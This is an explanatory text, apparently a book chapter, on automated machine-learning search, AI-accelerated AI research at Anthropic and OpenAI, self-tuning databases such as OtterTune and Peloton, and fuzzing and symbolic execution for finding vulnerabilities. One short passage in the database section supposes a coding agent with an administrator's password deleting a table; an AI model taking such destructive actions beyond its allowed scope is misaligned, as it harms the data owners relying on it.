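NASNet, which Google researchers also published in 2017, narrowed the controller's task further, to designing a small block of layers called a *cell*. People decided how to stack copies of the cell into a full network. This worked better. A small version of NASNet, with 3.3 million weights, had an error of 2.65% on CIFAR-10, close to that of human designs with about 26 million. The search took 2,000 GPU-days, or five and a half years on a single GPU, so finishing in "hours, or even minutes" required a very large number of GPUs.

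Other tools of the period chose among existing methods rather than designing new networks. Auto-sklearn, from the University of Freiburg, picks a method from a widely used Python library, along with its settings. MIT's Auto-Tuned Models did much the same, running many trials in parallel. Google Vizier is an internal Google service. A team specifies which settings can vary and within what limits, tries the values Vizier suggests, and reports the scores back. These tools often use Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to predict which values are worth trying next. They got less press attention than the controller but were closer to what a working data scientist needed.

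### Random search comes close

Researchers can test whether a controller is useful by comparing its layouts with ones chosen at random. Zoph and Le did this in their language experiment and found that the controller's best layouts were clearly better than random ones. Later teams were less careful, with one comparing its method with a single random layout and another with 24.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search a fair test by using two known ways of saving time. Training one layout fully on CIFAR-10 takes about four GPU-hours, so a few GPU-days allow only a few dozen attempts. Early stopping trains many random layouts briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains that quarter four times as long, and repeats. This covered over 700 layouts in nine GPU-days. Weight-sharing uses one large network that contains all possible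 layouts. Each training step picks a random layout and updates only the weights it uses. The software can then score thousands of layouts with these shared weights, in less than a minute each, and has to train only the best one from scratch.

Their main rival was DARTS, which also had no controller. It blended all the options for a layer, each with an adjustable strength, and used ordinary training to learn which option should be strongest.

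| Method | Average test error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet, controller | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Best of 24 random layouts, from the DARTS team | 3.29% | 4 |

DARTS was still ahead, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own random search six times, the results ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, so chance could easily explain a gap that small. On the language task, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 of DARTS, but a second run reached only 56.5.

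In the last row of the table, trying 24 random layouts produced a network with a lower error than the best of Zoph and Le's 12,800, and with less than a tenth of the weights. The improvement came from people, who had since drawn up a better set of layouts to choose from and developed better training methods. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

In defence of the elaborate methods, random search did worse than DARTS when it used the same settings, with an average error of 3.45% over four trials against 2.94%. Li and Talwalkar closed most of that gap by training the shared weights for longer, enlarging the network and scoring more layouts. A method called ProxylessNAS had also reached 2.08% in its best run, but it searched a different set of layouts, so, as Li and Talwalkar point out, nobody could tell whether the search method or the set of layouts was responsible.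 Random search is also a form of automation. A computer that tries 700 layouts without supervision saves an expert a great deal of work, even if it learns nothing from them. The finding counts against the more ambitious idea that a machine had learned to design networks well.

### From layouts to training code

A language model can search a much larger space than a list of filter sizes, because it can rewrite the program. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The loop is the same as in 2016, except that language models now propose the changes. People must still define a score that a computer can calculate.

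Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar task that the company runs on each of its new models. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while the results still pass the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

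This is strong evidence of progress between models, since they all had the same task. It is of little use for estimating how much faster Anthropic can train its real models. As the company warns in a footnote, the factor depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and code that engineers have tuned for years leaves much less. The comparison with people is also loose, because the researcher's factor comes with a time limit. A fair comparison would give both sides the same number of hours or the same budget.

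Another Anthropic project, from April 2026, gave agents more freedom to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments, which no tool of 2017 could have done. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

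### Measuring the pace of a whole company

Good results on a task with a fixed score don't settle how much AI speeds up AI development, because development also includes deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. The companies have published several figures on this speedup since the summer of 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, the AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

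IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic arrived at this figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic was using its own product to measure itself. Small rating errors can't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months, but the index measures who does the work, and a company can hand over a lot of work without getting faster.

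OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set this goal, defined it and judged that it had met it. Its agents now put in 3.1 working days for every one worked by a human in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading this figure as the number of researchers the agents could replace, since it only measures how much work people give them.

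The word "intern" seems fair, given the details OpenAI published. Somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, which may have inflated the success rates. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

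The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain this. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

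Anthropic's own recent estimates were lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, blogger thezvi's commentary on the assessment, cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier. The documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. METR explains in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that its figure is higher because it could include models that Anthropic had not released.

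Employees' impressions were far more dramatic. In informal polls they estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought. Even if they were accurate, they could be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the overall speed-up S when a share p of the original work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same:

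S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster, the overall speedup S would be 1 / (0.45 + 0.046), or about 2. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has described such bottlenecks, starting with human review of code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a company study which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

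Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning and have to take its judgement on trust. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to verify. He defends the removal on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which is a reasonable motive.

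A real speed-up due to AI now seems more likely than not, and a doubling is plausible. But METR found that AI still serves mainly as an assistant in research at Anthropic, so it is some way from developing its successor alone.

### Checking the next claim

The baseline deserves the most suspicion, because a small change in it can remove most of an effect. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also concedes that progress in the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow.

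Anthropic's test of research judgement is an even clearer case. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. To its credit, Anthropic published both figures. Someone who saw only the first might conclude that Claude already has better judgement than the company's researchers.

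A model found by search has to be tested on data that the search never used. Zoph and Le guided their search with the validation pictures and calculated the test error only once, for the winner. Li and Talwalkar were less strict in their CIFAR-10 experiment. They scored the random layouts on the test pictures and used the test error to choose which one to develop further, so their reported error of 2.85% is probably a little too low. The ranking can also depend on how long the candidates trained. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, the layout that was best of four after 100 rounds of training was the worst after 600.

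Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods, and none came with everything an outsider would need to reproduce its result exactly. Most of the teams reported only the best layout they had found, apparently from a single search, and one good run is weak evidence that a method works.

A better result may come from a bigger **computing budget** rather than a better method. NASNet used about 200 times as many GPU-days as random search with shared weights, and its error was 0.2 points lower. The $18,000 spent on Anthropic's agents may not be less than the cost of employing two researchers for a week, although the agents got much further. Comparisons should also include failed attempts and the tuning of the search itself, which published figures often omit.

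The methods section usually describes what people did. In all the experiments here, somebody had chosen the goal and expressed it as a number. This is easy for accuracy or speed but much harder for security. A search that optimizes only a model's accuracy, or the speed of its training code, does not select for removing security flaws and may well add new ones.

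## Running a database without an administrator

A database management system is software that stores an organisation's records and answers queries about them, such as which orders a customer placed last week. MySQL, Postgres and Oracle Database are well-known examples. Database administrators look after these systems. They choose configuration settings, or *knobs*, such as how much memory the system uses as a cache, and create indexes, which let it find a record without reading a whole table. They also make backups, decide who may see which data, and install patches, usually when few people are working.

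In 2017, three projects aimed to automate parts of a database administrator's job. OtterTune adjusted configuration settings, Peloton was supposed to run a whole database, and Oracle advertised a database that could patch itself. Only Oracle's claim concerned security, and it covered less than many people assumed.

### Too many knobs for trial and error

Administrators traditionally tune a database by copying it to a second machine, running a sample of real queries, changing a setting and running the queries again. In *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning*, Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues cite an estimate that many administrators spend nearly a quarter of their time on tuning. The default settings are often terrible, so administrators can't just keep them. In 2016, MySQL's defaults were still set for a machine with 160 MB of memory.

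Van Aken and colleagues ran experiments on MySQL to show why tuning is so slow. One reason is that settings affect one another. The buffer pool keeps recently used data in memory, and the log file records changes that have not yet reached their final place on disk. A large buffer pool helps much less if the log file is small, because MySQL then has to write to disk more often. Another reason is that raising a setting may help only up to a point. Enlarging the buffer pool made MySQL faster up to 1.5 GB, but beyond that the machine ran out of memory and MySQL slowed down.

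Good settings for one application can also be very bad for another. When the researchers switched from the best settings for one workload to the best settings for another, the second workload's latency (the time a request takes) fell by 90%, but the first's rose by 3,500%.

Trying every combination of knob values is impossible. Ten knobs with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations, and testing them all at five minutes each would take about 95,000 years. Real systems have hundreds of knobs. Over 15 years, the number of knobs roughly tripled in Postgres and grew almost sixfold in MySQL.

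### What OtterTune learned from earlier databases

Earlier tuning tools started from scratch with every new database. OtterTune, which Van Aken and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, stored the results of all its earlier sessions and reused them. To build up this data, the researchers ran more than 30,000 trials on each database system, using random settings and variations of two standard benchmarks.

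After each trial, OtterTune collects the system's internal metrics, such as the number of pages read from disk. MySQL provides 131 of these and Postgres 57, but many are near-duplicates. For example, MySQL counts the data it reads in both bytes and pages. OtterTune removes the duplicates with two standard methods. Factor analysis describes each metric as a mixture of a few underlying factors, so metrics that rise and fall together get similar mixtures. K-means clustering then groups similar metrics, and OtterTune keeps the one closest to the centre of each group, which leaves nine for MySQL. Nobody has to tell the software what any metric means, but without that information it can't filter out useless ones, so some remain.

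The next task is to rank the knobs. OtterTune uses Lasso, a form of regression that looks for the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the latency in trial i and xᵢⱼ is the setting of knob j in that trial. The first sum measures how badly the weights predict the latencies. The second adds a penalty for every weight that isn't zero. OtterTune starts with λ large enough to force all the weights to zero, then lowers it in small steps and ranks the knobs in the order their weights become non-zero. The x values also include squares and products of knob settings, so the regression can fit curved effects and interactions like the one between the buffer pool and the log file.

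OtterTune starts with the top four knobs and adds two more every hour. In 15-hour tests, this worked at least as well as tuning any fixed number of them. Tuning many knobs from the start often gave worse results on MySQL and Postgres, because the unimportant ones added noise.

Finally, OtterTune looks for the earlier workload that most resembles the new one. It sorts the metric values into ten bins so that metrics with large numbers don't dominate. It then compares the workloads' metrics under the same settings and picks the earlier workload with the smallest average distance from the new one. It repeats the comparison after each trial because the best match often changes during the first few.

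### Choosing the next trial

OtterTune chooses its trials by Bayesian optimisation, which some of the AutoML tools also used. The method needs a model that predicts the result of an untried configuration and estimates the likely error of that prediction. It also needs a rule for using these predictions and error estimates to choose the next trial.

The model in OtterTune is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the latencies of all possible configurations as random quantities with a joint normal distribution, in which similar configurations have strongly correlated latencies. A measurement therefore changes the predictions for similar configurations a lot and those for distant ones very little. After a single exact measurement y, the prediction μ for a configuration x and its standard deviation σ are

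μ(x) = m + ρ · (y − m)

σ(x) = s · √(1 − ρ²)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation assumed before any trial, and ρ is the correlation between x and the measured configuration. With more measurements, the formulas need matrices but work in the same way.

The rule is to pick the configuration with the largest *expected improvement*. If f is the lowest latency so far, this is

EI(x) = (f − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (f − μ)/σ

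Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The result is the average amount by which x would beat the record, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. A configuration can score well because the model predicts a low latency or because the prediction is very uncertain.

This example uses two knobs and invented numbers. Before any trial, the model predicts a latency of 400 milliseconds (ms) with a standard deviation of 100 ms. The first trial uses a 4 GB buffer pool and a 1 GB log file, and the latency is 300 ms. The example uses the correlation ρ = exp(−d²/2), where d² = (difference in buffer pool / 4 GB)² + (difference in log file / 1 GB)².

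| Candidate (buffer pool, log file) | Correlation ρ | Predicted latency μ | Standard deviation σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB, 1 GB | 0.97 | 303 ms | 25 ms | 8.4 ms |
| 8 GB, 1 GB | 0.61 | 339 ms | 80 ms | 15.9 ms |
| 8 GB, 2 GB | 0.37 | 363 ms | 93 ms | 13.7 ms |
| 12 GB, 3 GB | 0.02 | 398 ms | 100 ms | 8.6 ms |

The tuner tries 8 GB and 1 GB next, although the model predicts this will be slower than the first trial. The candidate at 5 GB is too similar to the first trial to gain much, and the model has almost no information about the one at 12 GB. Each new trial reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, so the search gradually concentrates on the best region.

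With only one trial, the model would predict the same score for a 3 GB buffer pool as for a 5 GB one, so its predictions don't show whether to make the pool larger or smaller. OtterTune therefore also gives the Gaussian process the old results from the matching workload, but treats them as noisier than new measurements because the match is never exact.

An earlier tool, iTuned, also used Gaussian processes but began every session with ten exploratory trials. On TPC-C, a benchmark that simulates order processing, OtterTune found good settings within 30 minutes for MySQL and 45 minutes for Postgres. iTuned took one to two hours to make any major improvement.

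### OtterTune against the experts

Van Aken and colleagues tested OtterTune on MySQL, Postgres and Vector, a system for analysing large amounts of data. Their main result was that in under an hour, OtterTune found settings that gave 58–94% lower latency than the default settings or those from other tuning tools. The comparison with human experts is more informative, because this range mixes weak baselines with stronger ones, and any useful tuning tool should beat MySQL's defaults.

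A MySQL expert with over 15 years of experience and a Postgres expert who had tuned more than 100 production databases each tuned their system for TPC-C. The table compares the performance of OtterTune's settings with that of the experts' settings, those from a free tuning script for each system, and those Amazon uses in its database service.

| OtterTune compared with | MySQL | Postgres |
|---|---|---|
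| Tuning script | 35% better throughput, 60% better latency | 12% better throughput, similar latency |
| Amazon's settings | 22% better throughput, 57% better latency | 32% better throughput, similar latency |
| Human expert | Slightly worse | 12% better throughput, similar latency |

OtterTune tuned databases about as well as an expert, which is impressive, but the comparison used only one expert per system and a single benchmark, so it can't establish more than that. Each expert also finished in about 20 minutes, without 30,000 earlier trials to draw on. OtterTune's main advantage is that a company with a thousand databases could run it on all of them.

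The Postgres script is a useful baseline, like random search in the last section. It uses fixed rules to choose settings based on the machine's memory size and the type of workload. It takes 30 seconds to run, and its settings did as well as the human expert's. Much of the benefit of tuning Postgres for this benchmark apparently comes from replacing bad defaults, which doesn't require machine learning.

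There was no expert for Vector, and OtterTune's lead over iTuned was smaller there. Vector accepts only reasonable values for important knobs, so there were fewer bad settings to avoid. Some of the difficulty of tuning MySQL and Postgres comes from the many unreasonable values they accept.

### Peloton, the "self-driving" database

An administrator still had to start OtterTune, tell it what to optimise and decide when to stop. In *Self-Driving Database Management Systems*, Pavlo, Angulo and colleagues (2017) wanted to remove the administrator from such decisions. Their system, Peloton, would prepare for future demand instead of reacting to problems.

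Peloton first groups similar queries and uses neural networks to forecast how many of each group will arrive. It then evaluates actions such as adding an index, moving data or changing a knob. It calculates the benefit of an action by multiplying the time it would save per query by the expected number of queries, with more weight on near-term forecasts because they are usually more accurate. It weighs that benefit against how long the action takes and how much it slows the database down meanwhile. Peloton looks for the best sequence of actions over the forecast period, carries out only the first action, and then plans again with new data. Self-driving vehicles use the same method, called receding-horizon control.

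The first results covered only a small part of this plan. Pavlo and colleagues took 52 million queries from a month of traffic on a discussion website, trained the networks on three weeks of the data and tested them on the rest. The forecasts were off by 11.3% an hour ahead and 13.2% a day ahead. The researchers then let Peloton control one type of action, whether to store data by row, which suits frequent changes, or by column, which suits analysis. In a simulated workload with transactions by day and analysis by night, Peloton used a mixture of the two layouts that handled both kinds of work well.

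Even the full design left some of the administrator's work to people. Pavlo and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on information from outside the system, such as deciding who should have access or whether the data are correct. Peloton's list of actions also doesn't include checking its own code for flaws. If that code had contained the leaking copying routine, Peloton might have found a way to run the routine faster without detecting the leak.

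Pavlo's group later built another system, NoisePage. In 2021, Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues wrote in *Make Your Database System Dream of Electric Sheep* that a truly self-driving database "is yet to come".

### What "patches itself" meant at Oracle

On 2 October 2017, Oracle (2017) announced its Autonomous Database, which "automatically upgrades and patches itself while running". "The automation does everything," said Larry Ellison, the company's chairman. Oracle also called the product "self-repairing", but meant that it protected against downtime. It promised 99.995% availability, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

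The press made this sound like a database that repairs its own security flaws, as in Peterson's article *Oracle announces a new automated database that can patch cybersecurity flaws itself*. According to ITPro's *View From the Airport* (2017), Ellison told his audience that the database could have stopped the breach at the credit agency Equifax.

Oracle's documents describe something more ordinary. Oracle (2018) lists the automatic application of security updates among the product's "self-securing" features. The database can apply only updates that already exist, and in 2017 people were finding the flaws that needed fixing. Two weeks after Ellison's announcement, Oracle (2017) published its regular quarterly advisory with 252 new security fixes, six of them for Oracle Database Server. The advisory credits many of the people who reported the flaws, including Daniel Ekberg of the Swedish Public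 Employment Service, who reported one in the core of the database.

According to Oracle's current documentation, *View Patch and Maintenance Window Information, Set the Patch Level*, its operations and development teams test each patch in several stages. Databases set to the "Early" patch level receive it a week before those set to "Regular", so customers can try it on test systems first. During installation, the service starts the database on other machines and sends new connections there. Existing connections have five minutes to finish before the service cuts them off and patches the original machines. According to another Oracle page, the company normally patches every two weeks but installs critical security fixes as soon as they are available.

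Sometimes a patch breaks something that used to work. Software monitors the databases for such regressions and sends Oracle's staff a bug report with diagnostic data. They can remove all or part of the patch, switch it off with a setting, or issue another fix. Oracle's stated objective is zero regressions in customers' production databases, though this is not a guarantee.

Oracle automated installation and part of the testing before release, out of the six steps in the life of a flaw. An automatic installer only applies patches that already exist, so if nobody has noticed the missing comparison in the copying routine, the routine keeps leaking. Installation also doesn't need machine learning, since schedules, staged releases and rollback are established engineering practices. Automating it is still valuable. In its October 2017 advisory, Oracle mentions reports of attacks that succeeded because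 customers had not installed existing fixes.

### From the laboratory to a bank

OtterTune's early tests used artificial benchmarks and small cloud machines. *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services* (Van Aken, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a study closer to real use, done with the French bank Société Générale. The bank's Oracle database served a ticketing application and ran on storage shared with other systems. The study lasted ten months, according to OtterTune, the company that grew out of the project.

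The study compared the Gaussian process with a deep neural network and a reinforcement-learning method. OtterTune's slides for a Postgres conference report that all three performed about equally well, so the choice of learning method seems to matter less than one might expect. The improvement over the existing business configuration, a much more meaningful baseline than the defaults, was about 45%, according to an AI-written summary of the *Inquiry*. But the tests used recordings of the real workload, so they are better evidence that OtterTune can find good settings than that it can safely experiment on a live database.

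Van Aken, Pavlo and their colleague Bohan Zhang decided to form the company in February 2020, and OtterTune (2022) announced $12 million in new funding two years later. In practice, they had to add limits on the knobs, tuning schedules and explanations of the recommendations, none of which improves the underlying search. According to the conference slides, the company's biggest challenge was the business side rather than the technology. Pavlo wrote in *Databases in 2024* (2025) that the company "is dead". A method can work without enough customers paying for it, so the company's end doesn't show that automatic tuning fails.

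*Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter* finds the same three parts in later tuning systems as in OtterTune: selecting knobs, searching for good values and reusing old data. The search typically uses Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning. The range of things to configure has grown, and *Automatic Configuration Tuning on Cloud Database* (Zhang and Babar, 2024) includes hardware and the design of the database itself.

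Language models let tuning tools use manuals, a source of information that OtterTune lacked. An early example is DB-BERT, whose paper's title describes it as a tool that "reads the manual". A manual can warn that a fast setting makes recovery slower, which five minutes of latency measurements would not show. But manuals describe typical cases, and a language model can misread them or apply advice meant for another version, so somebody still has to measure the effect of its suggestions.

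The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 can do most of an administrator's tuning work, but their flexibility makes them riskier than OtterTune. An agent with an administrator's password can delete a table, which is impossible for a tuner that can only return numbers for ten knobs. Denying the agent's account permission to change the data is safer than telling the agent to leave the data alone.

### When the tuner makes things worse

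A bad configuration can stop a database. If several knobs are each set to use most of the memory, the system may fail to start or become unresponsive because it keeps moving data between memory and disk. Van Aken and colleagues had to restrict the ranges of some knobs by hand for this reason when they collected their training data. OtterTune also set one Postgres knob to 18 GB on a machine with 15 GB of memory. This did little harm because that knob is only a hint for planning queries, but the same mistake with a knob that allocates memory could have been serious.

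Bayesian optimisation makes such problems more likely on a live system, because it deliberately tries settings with uncertain results. Some changes also require a restart, which took about a minute for MySQL in the tests, and OtterTune did not account for this delay. It is safest to test settings on a copy of the database with recorded queries and move only the best ones to the live database. If there is no copy, the administrator can set hard limits, allow only knobs that don't need a restart, and have ordinary code outside the model restore the last good configuration as soon as latency or errors pass a fixed threshold.

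Changes in the workload are harder to notice. Settings that worked very well last week may be slow today, or the tuner may keep switching settings. *Towards A Completely Self-Driven Dbms*, a personal blog post about OtterTune's problems in practice, describes bugs in customers' software pipelines that caused sudden spikes in database use. The engineers sometimes needed days to find the cause, and meanwhile the tuner could adapt the database to the workload the bug had created. Pausing tuning during unusual periods helps, as does running the old and new settings on the same recorded queries, because otherwise a drop in database use can be mistaken for an improvement from the new settings.

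Peloton's designers planned ways to reverse certain actions, so that the system could, for example, drop an index it had added. They also wanted administrators to be able to override the system, with an expiry date so that a bad human decision wouldn't last forever. Both are sensible, but reversing a change to the settings doesn't undo everything that happened while it was in force.

This matters most for durability, the guarantee that a transaction survives a crash once the database has confirmed it. Postgres regularly writes changed data to its final place on disk, which is called a checkpoint. After a crash, it has to replay only the changes logged since the last checkpoint. Fewer checkpoints mean less work in normal operation but a longer recovery. One knob sets how many log files Postgres may fill between checkpoints. The human expert, the tuning script and Amazon chose values from 16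 to 64. OtterTune chose 540, which Van Aken and colleagues call impractical because recovery would take too long. OtterTune was tuning only for latency and nothing crashed during the tests, so the measurements showed the benefit of fewer checkpoints but not the longer recovery.

The human MySQL expert went further and relaxed the settings that guarantee a transaction is durable once it is confirmed, so a crash could lose transactions that users believed were safe. This may have contributed to the expert's narrow lead over OtterTune. The researchers had put those settings on a list that OtterTune was not allowed to change, because the software had no way to work out which settings could cause data loss.

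Rollback can't recover lost transactions, so the limits have to be in place before tuning starts. The administrator can forbid the tuner from changing the dangerous knobs and set a maximum recovery time that every configuration must meet. To test a configuration, they can cut the power to a copy of the database during a benchmark, time the recovery, and check that every confirmed transaction is still there.

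## Finding vulnerabilities

A tool that looks for vulnerabilities can't measure its progress the way a database tuner can by checking latency after every trial. An input either triggers the flaw or doesn't, and almost none do. In 2016 and 2017, the two main methods were coverage-guided fuzzing, which instead measures how much of the program's code an input reaches, and symbolic execution, which calculates an input that leads to the flaw. Researchers were also starting to add machine learning to the search, but at first it helped only a little.

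### Fuzzing with feedback

The simplest fuzzer changes random bytes in a valid file, runs the program on the result and keeps any file that causes a crash. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer of the period, also keeps files that reach parts of the program earlier files did not. *Not all bytes are equal* (Rajpal, Blum and Singh, 2017) describes how AFL works.

1. AFL takes a file from its queue, which at first contains only the valid files that the user supplied.
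2. It changes the file. It starts with small, systematic changes, such as flipping one, two or four bits or adding a small number to a byte. Later it makes between 2 and 128 changes at once, and may delete or copy whole sections.
3. It runs the program on the new file and sets the file aside if the program crashes.
4. If the file made new code run, or changed how often some piece of code ran, AFL adds it to the queue.

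Keeping inputs that reach new code lets AFL succeed with far fewer guesses. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A random guess at all four succeeds about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts. But if the server checks the bytes one after another, a message with the correct first byte reaches the second check, which is new code. AFL keeps that message and only has to guess the next byte, so about a thousand guesses at the right positions are enough. If the server compares all four bytes in a single instruction, a partly correct message reaches no new code, and AFL again needs billions of guesses.

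### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution handles the four bytes easily. It runs the program with unknowns in place of the input and records a condition at every branch. The conditions along one route form the *path condition*. A program called a constraint solver then looks for input values that satisfy all of them.

In the copying routine, let n be the number the client sends and ℓ the length of the text. The routine reads too far if n > ℓ. In the flawed version, nothing on the path rules this out, so the solver can return n = 6 and ℓ = 5, which gives the message "6, hello". In the corrected version, the program reaches the copy only if n ≤ ℓ, so the solver has to satisfy

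n ≤ ℓ and n > ℓ

This has no solution, which proves that no message on this path can cause the error. A fuzzer would have to try every possible message to prove that. *Benchmarking Symbolic Execution Using Constraint Problems* (2020) also notes that symbolic execution tests each path only once, while a simple fuzzer may follow the same path many times.

The number of paths is a problem, because a program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ of them, or about a billion. Real programs make far more decisions. Solving the conditions is also slow, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) calls it the main bottleneck. One remedy is *concolic* execution, which runs the program on an actual input and collects the conditions along the path it takes. The solver doesn't have to check whether that path is possible, because the program has just taken it. Microsoft's SAGE worked this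 way.

Both methods need a way to recognise a failure, usually a crash or a sanitizer report. If a server mistakenly gives every visitor administrator rights, nothing crashes, so neither method reports the mistake unless somebody has written a check for it.

### A neural network inside the fuzzer

Most of the changes AFL makes to input files reach no new code. In a picture file, a few bytes in the header determine which parts of the program run, while most of the rest pass through the same short loops. Rajpal and colleagues at Microsoft ran AFL for 24 hours, recorded which changes reached new code, and used these records to train neural networks to predict which bytes were worth changing. Their modified fuzzer skipped changes that touched too few promising bytes. For each file, it had a 50% chance of using AFL's ordinary method instead, so that it kept exploring.

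The table shows the results after another 24 hours on new files. The coverage figures in the third column come from the best of 12 networks for each program.

| File type | Code coverage, plain AFL | Code coverage, best network | Distinct crashes, plain AFL | Distinct crashes, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF (Linux programs) | 12.20% | 13.46% | 0 | More than 20 |
| PNG (pictures) | 2.20% | 2.43% | None reported | None reported |
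| XML (structured text) | 2.09% | 2.11% | About 80 | About 110 |
| PDF (documents) | 11.63% | 11.80% | None reported | None reported |

The crashes are the most impressive result, although many crashes can come from one bug, as Mayhem's scan of Debian showed. On PDF files, nine of the 12 networks did worse than plain AFL, partly because a network could take several seconds to process a large file. The comparison also favoured the networks. Rajpal and colleagues ran 16 copies of plain AFL on a 16-core machine, but ran only eight copies of the modified version and reserved the other eight cores for the network. They then compared averages per copy, so each modified copy had twice the hardware and also benefited from the earlier day of fuzzing.

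Random changes to a PDF file usually produce a file that the program being tested rejects at once. A fuzzer can avoid this with a grammar, a description of what valid files look like, but the PDF specification is over 1,300 pages long. In another Microsoft project, *Learn&Fuzz*, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017) instead had a neural network learn the rules from about 63,000 text objects, the units that make up a PDF file, by learning to predict the next character. The network could then write new objects, and at best, the PDF reader in Microsoft's Edge browser accepted 97% of the files containing them.

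Files that follow every rule are a problem for a fuzzer because they never reach the code that handles errors. Godefroid and colleagues therefore added mistakes deliberately. Whenever the network gave the next character a probability above 90%, their software replaced it one time in ten with the least likely character. With 30,000 files, this method reached 567,634 instructions in the reader software, compared with 564,195 for random changes to existing objects.

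That is a gain of 0.6%, but most of those instructions run regardless of what the new object contains. If we count only the instructions beyond the 494,652 that the three original files reach by themselves, the gain is about 5%. Neither method found a bug in these tests. A longer run of nearly five days, using random changes to the network's objects, found one, which Microsoft fixed. Microsoft had already fuzzed this PDF reader for months and fixed the bugs it found, so finding one more is a respectable result. However, Godefroid and colleagues report no five-day run on existing objects for comparison.

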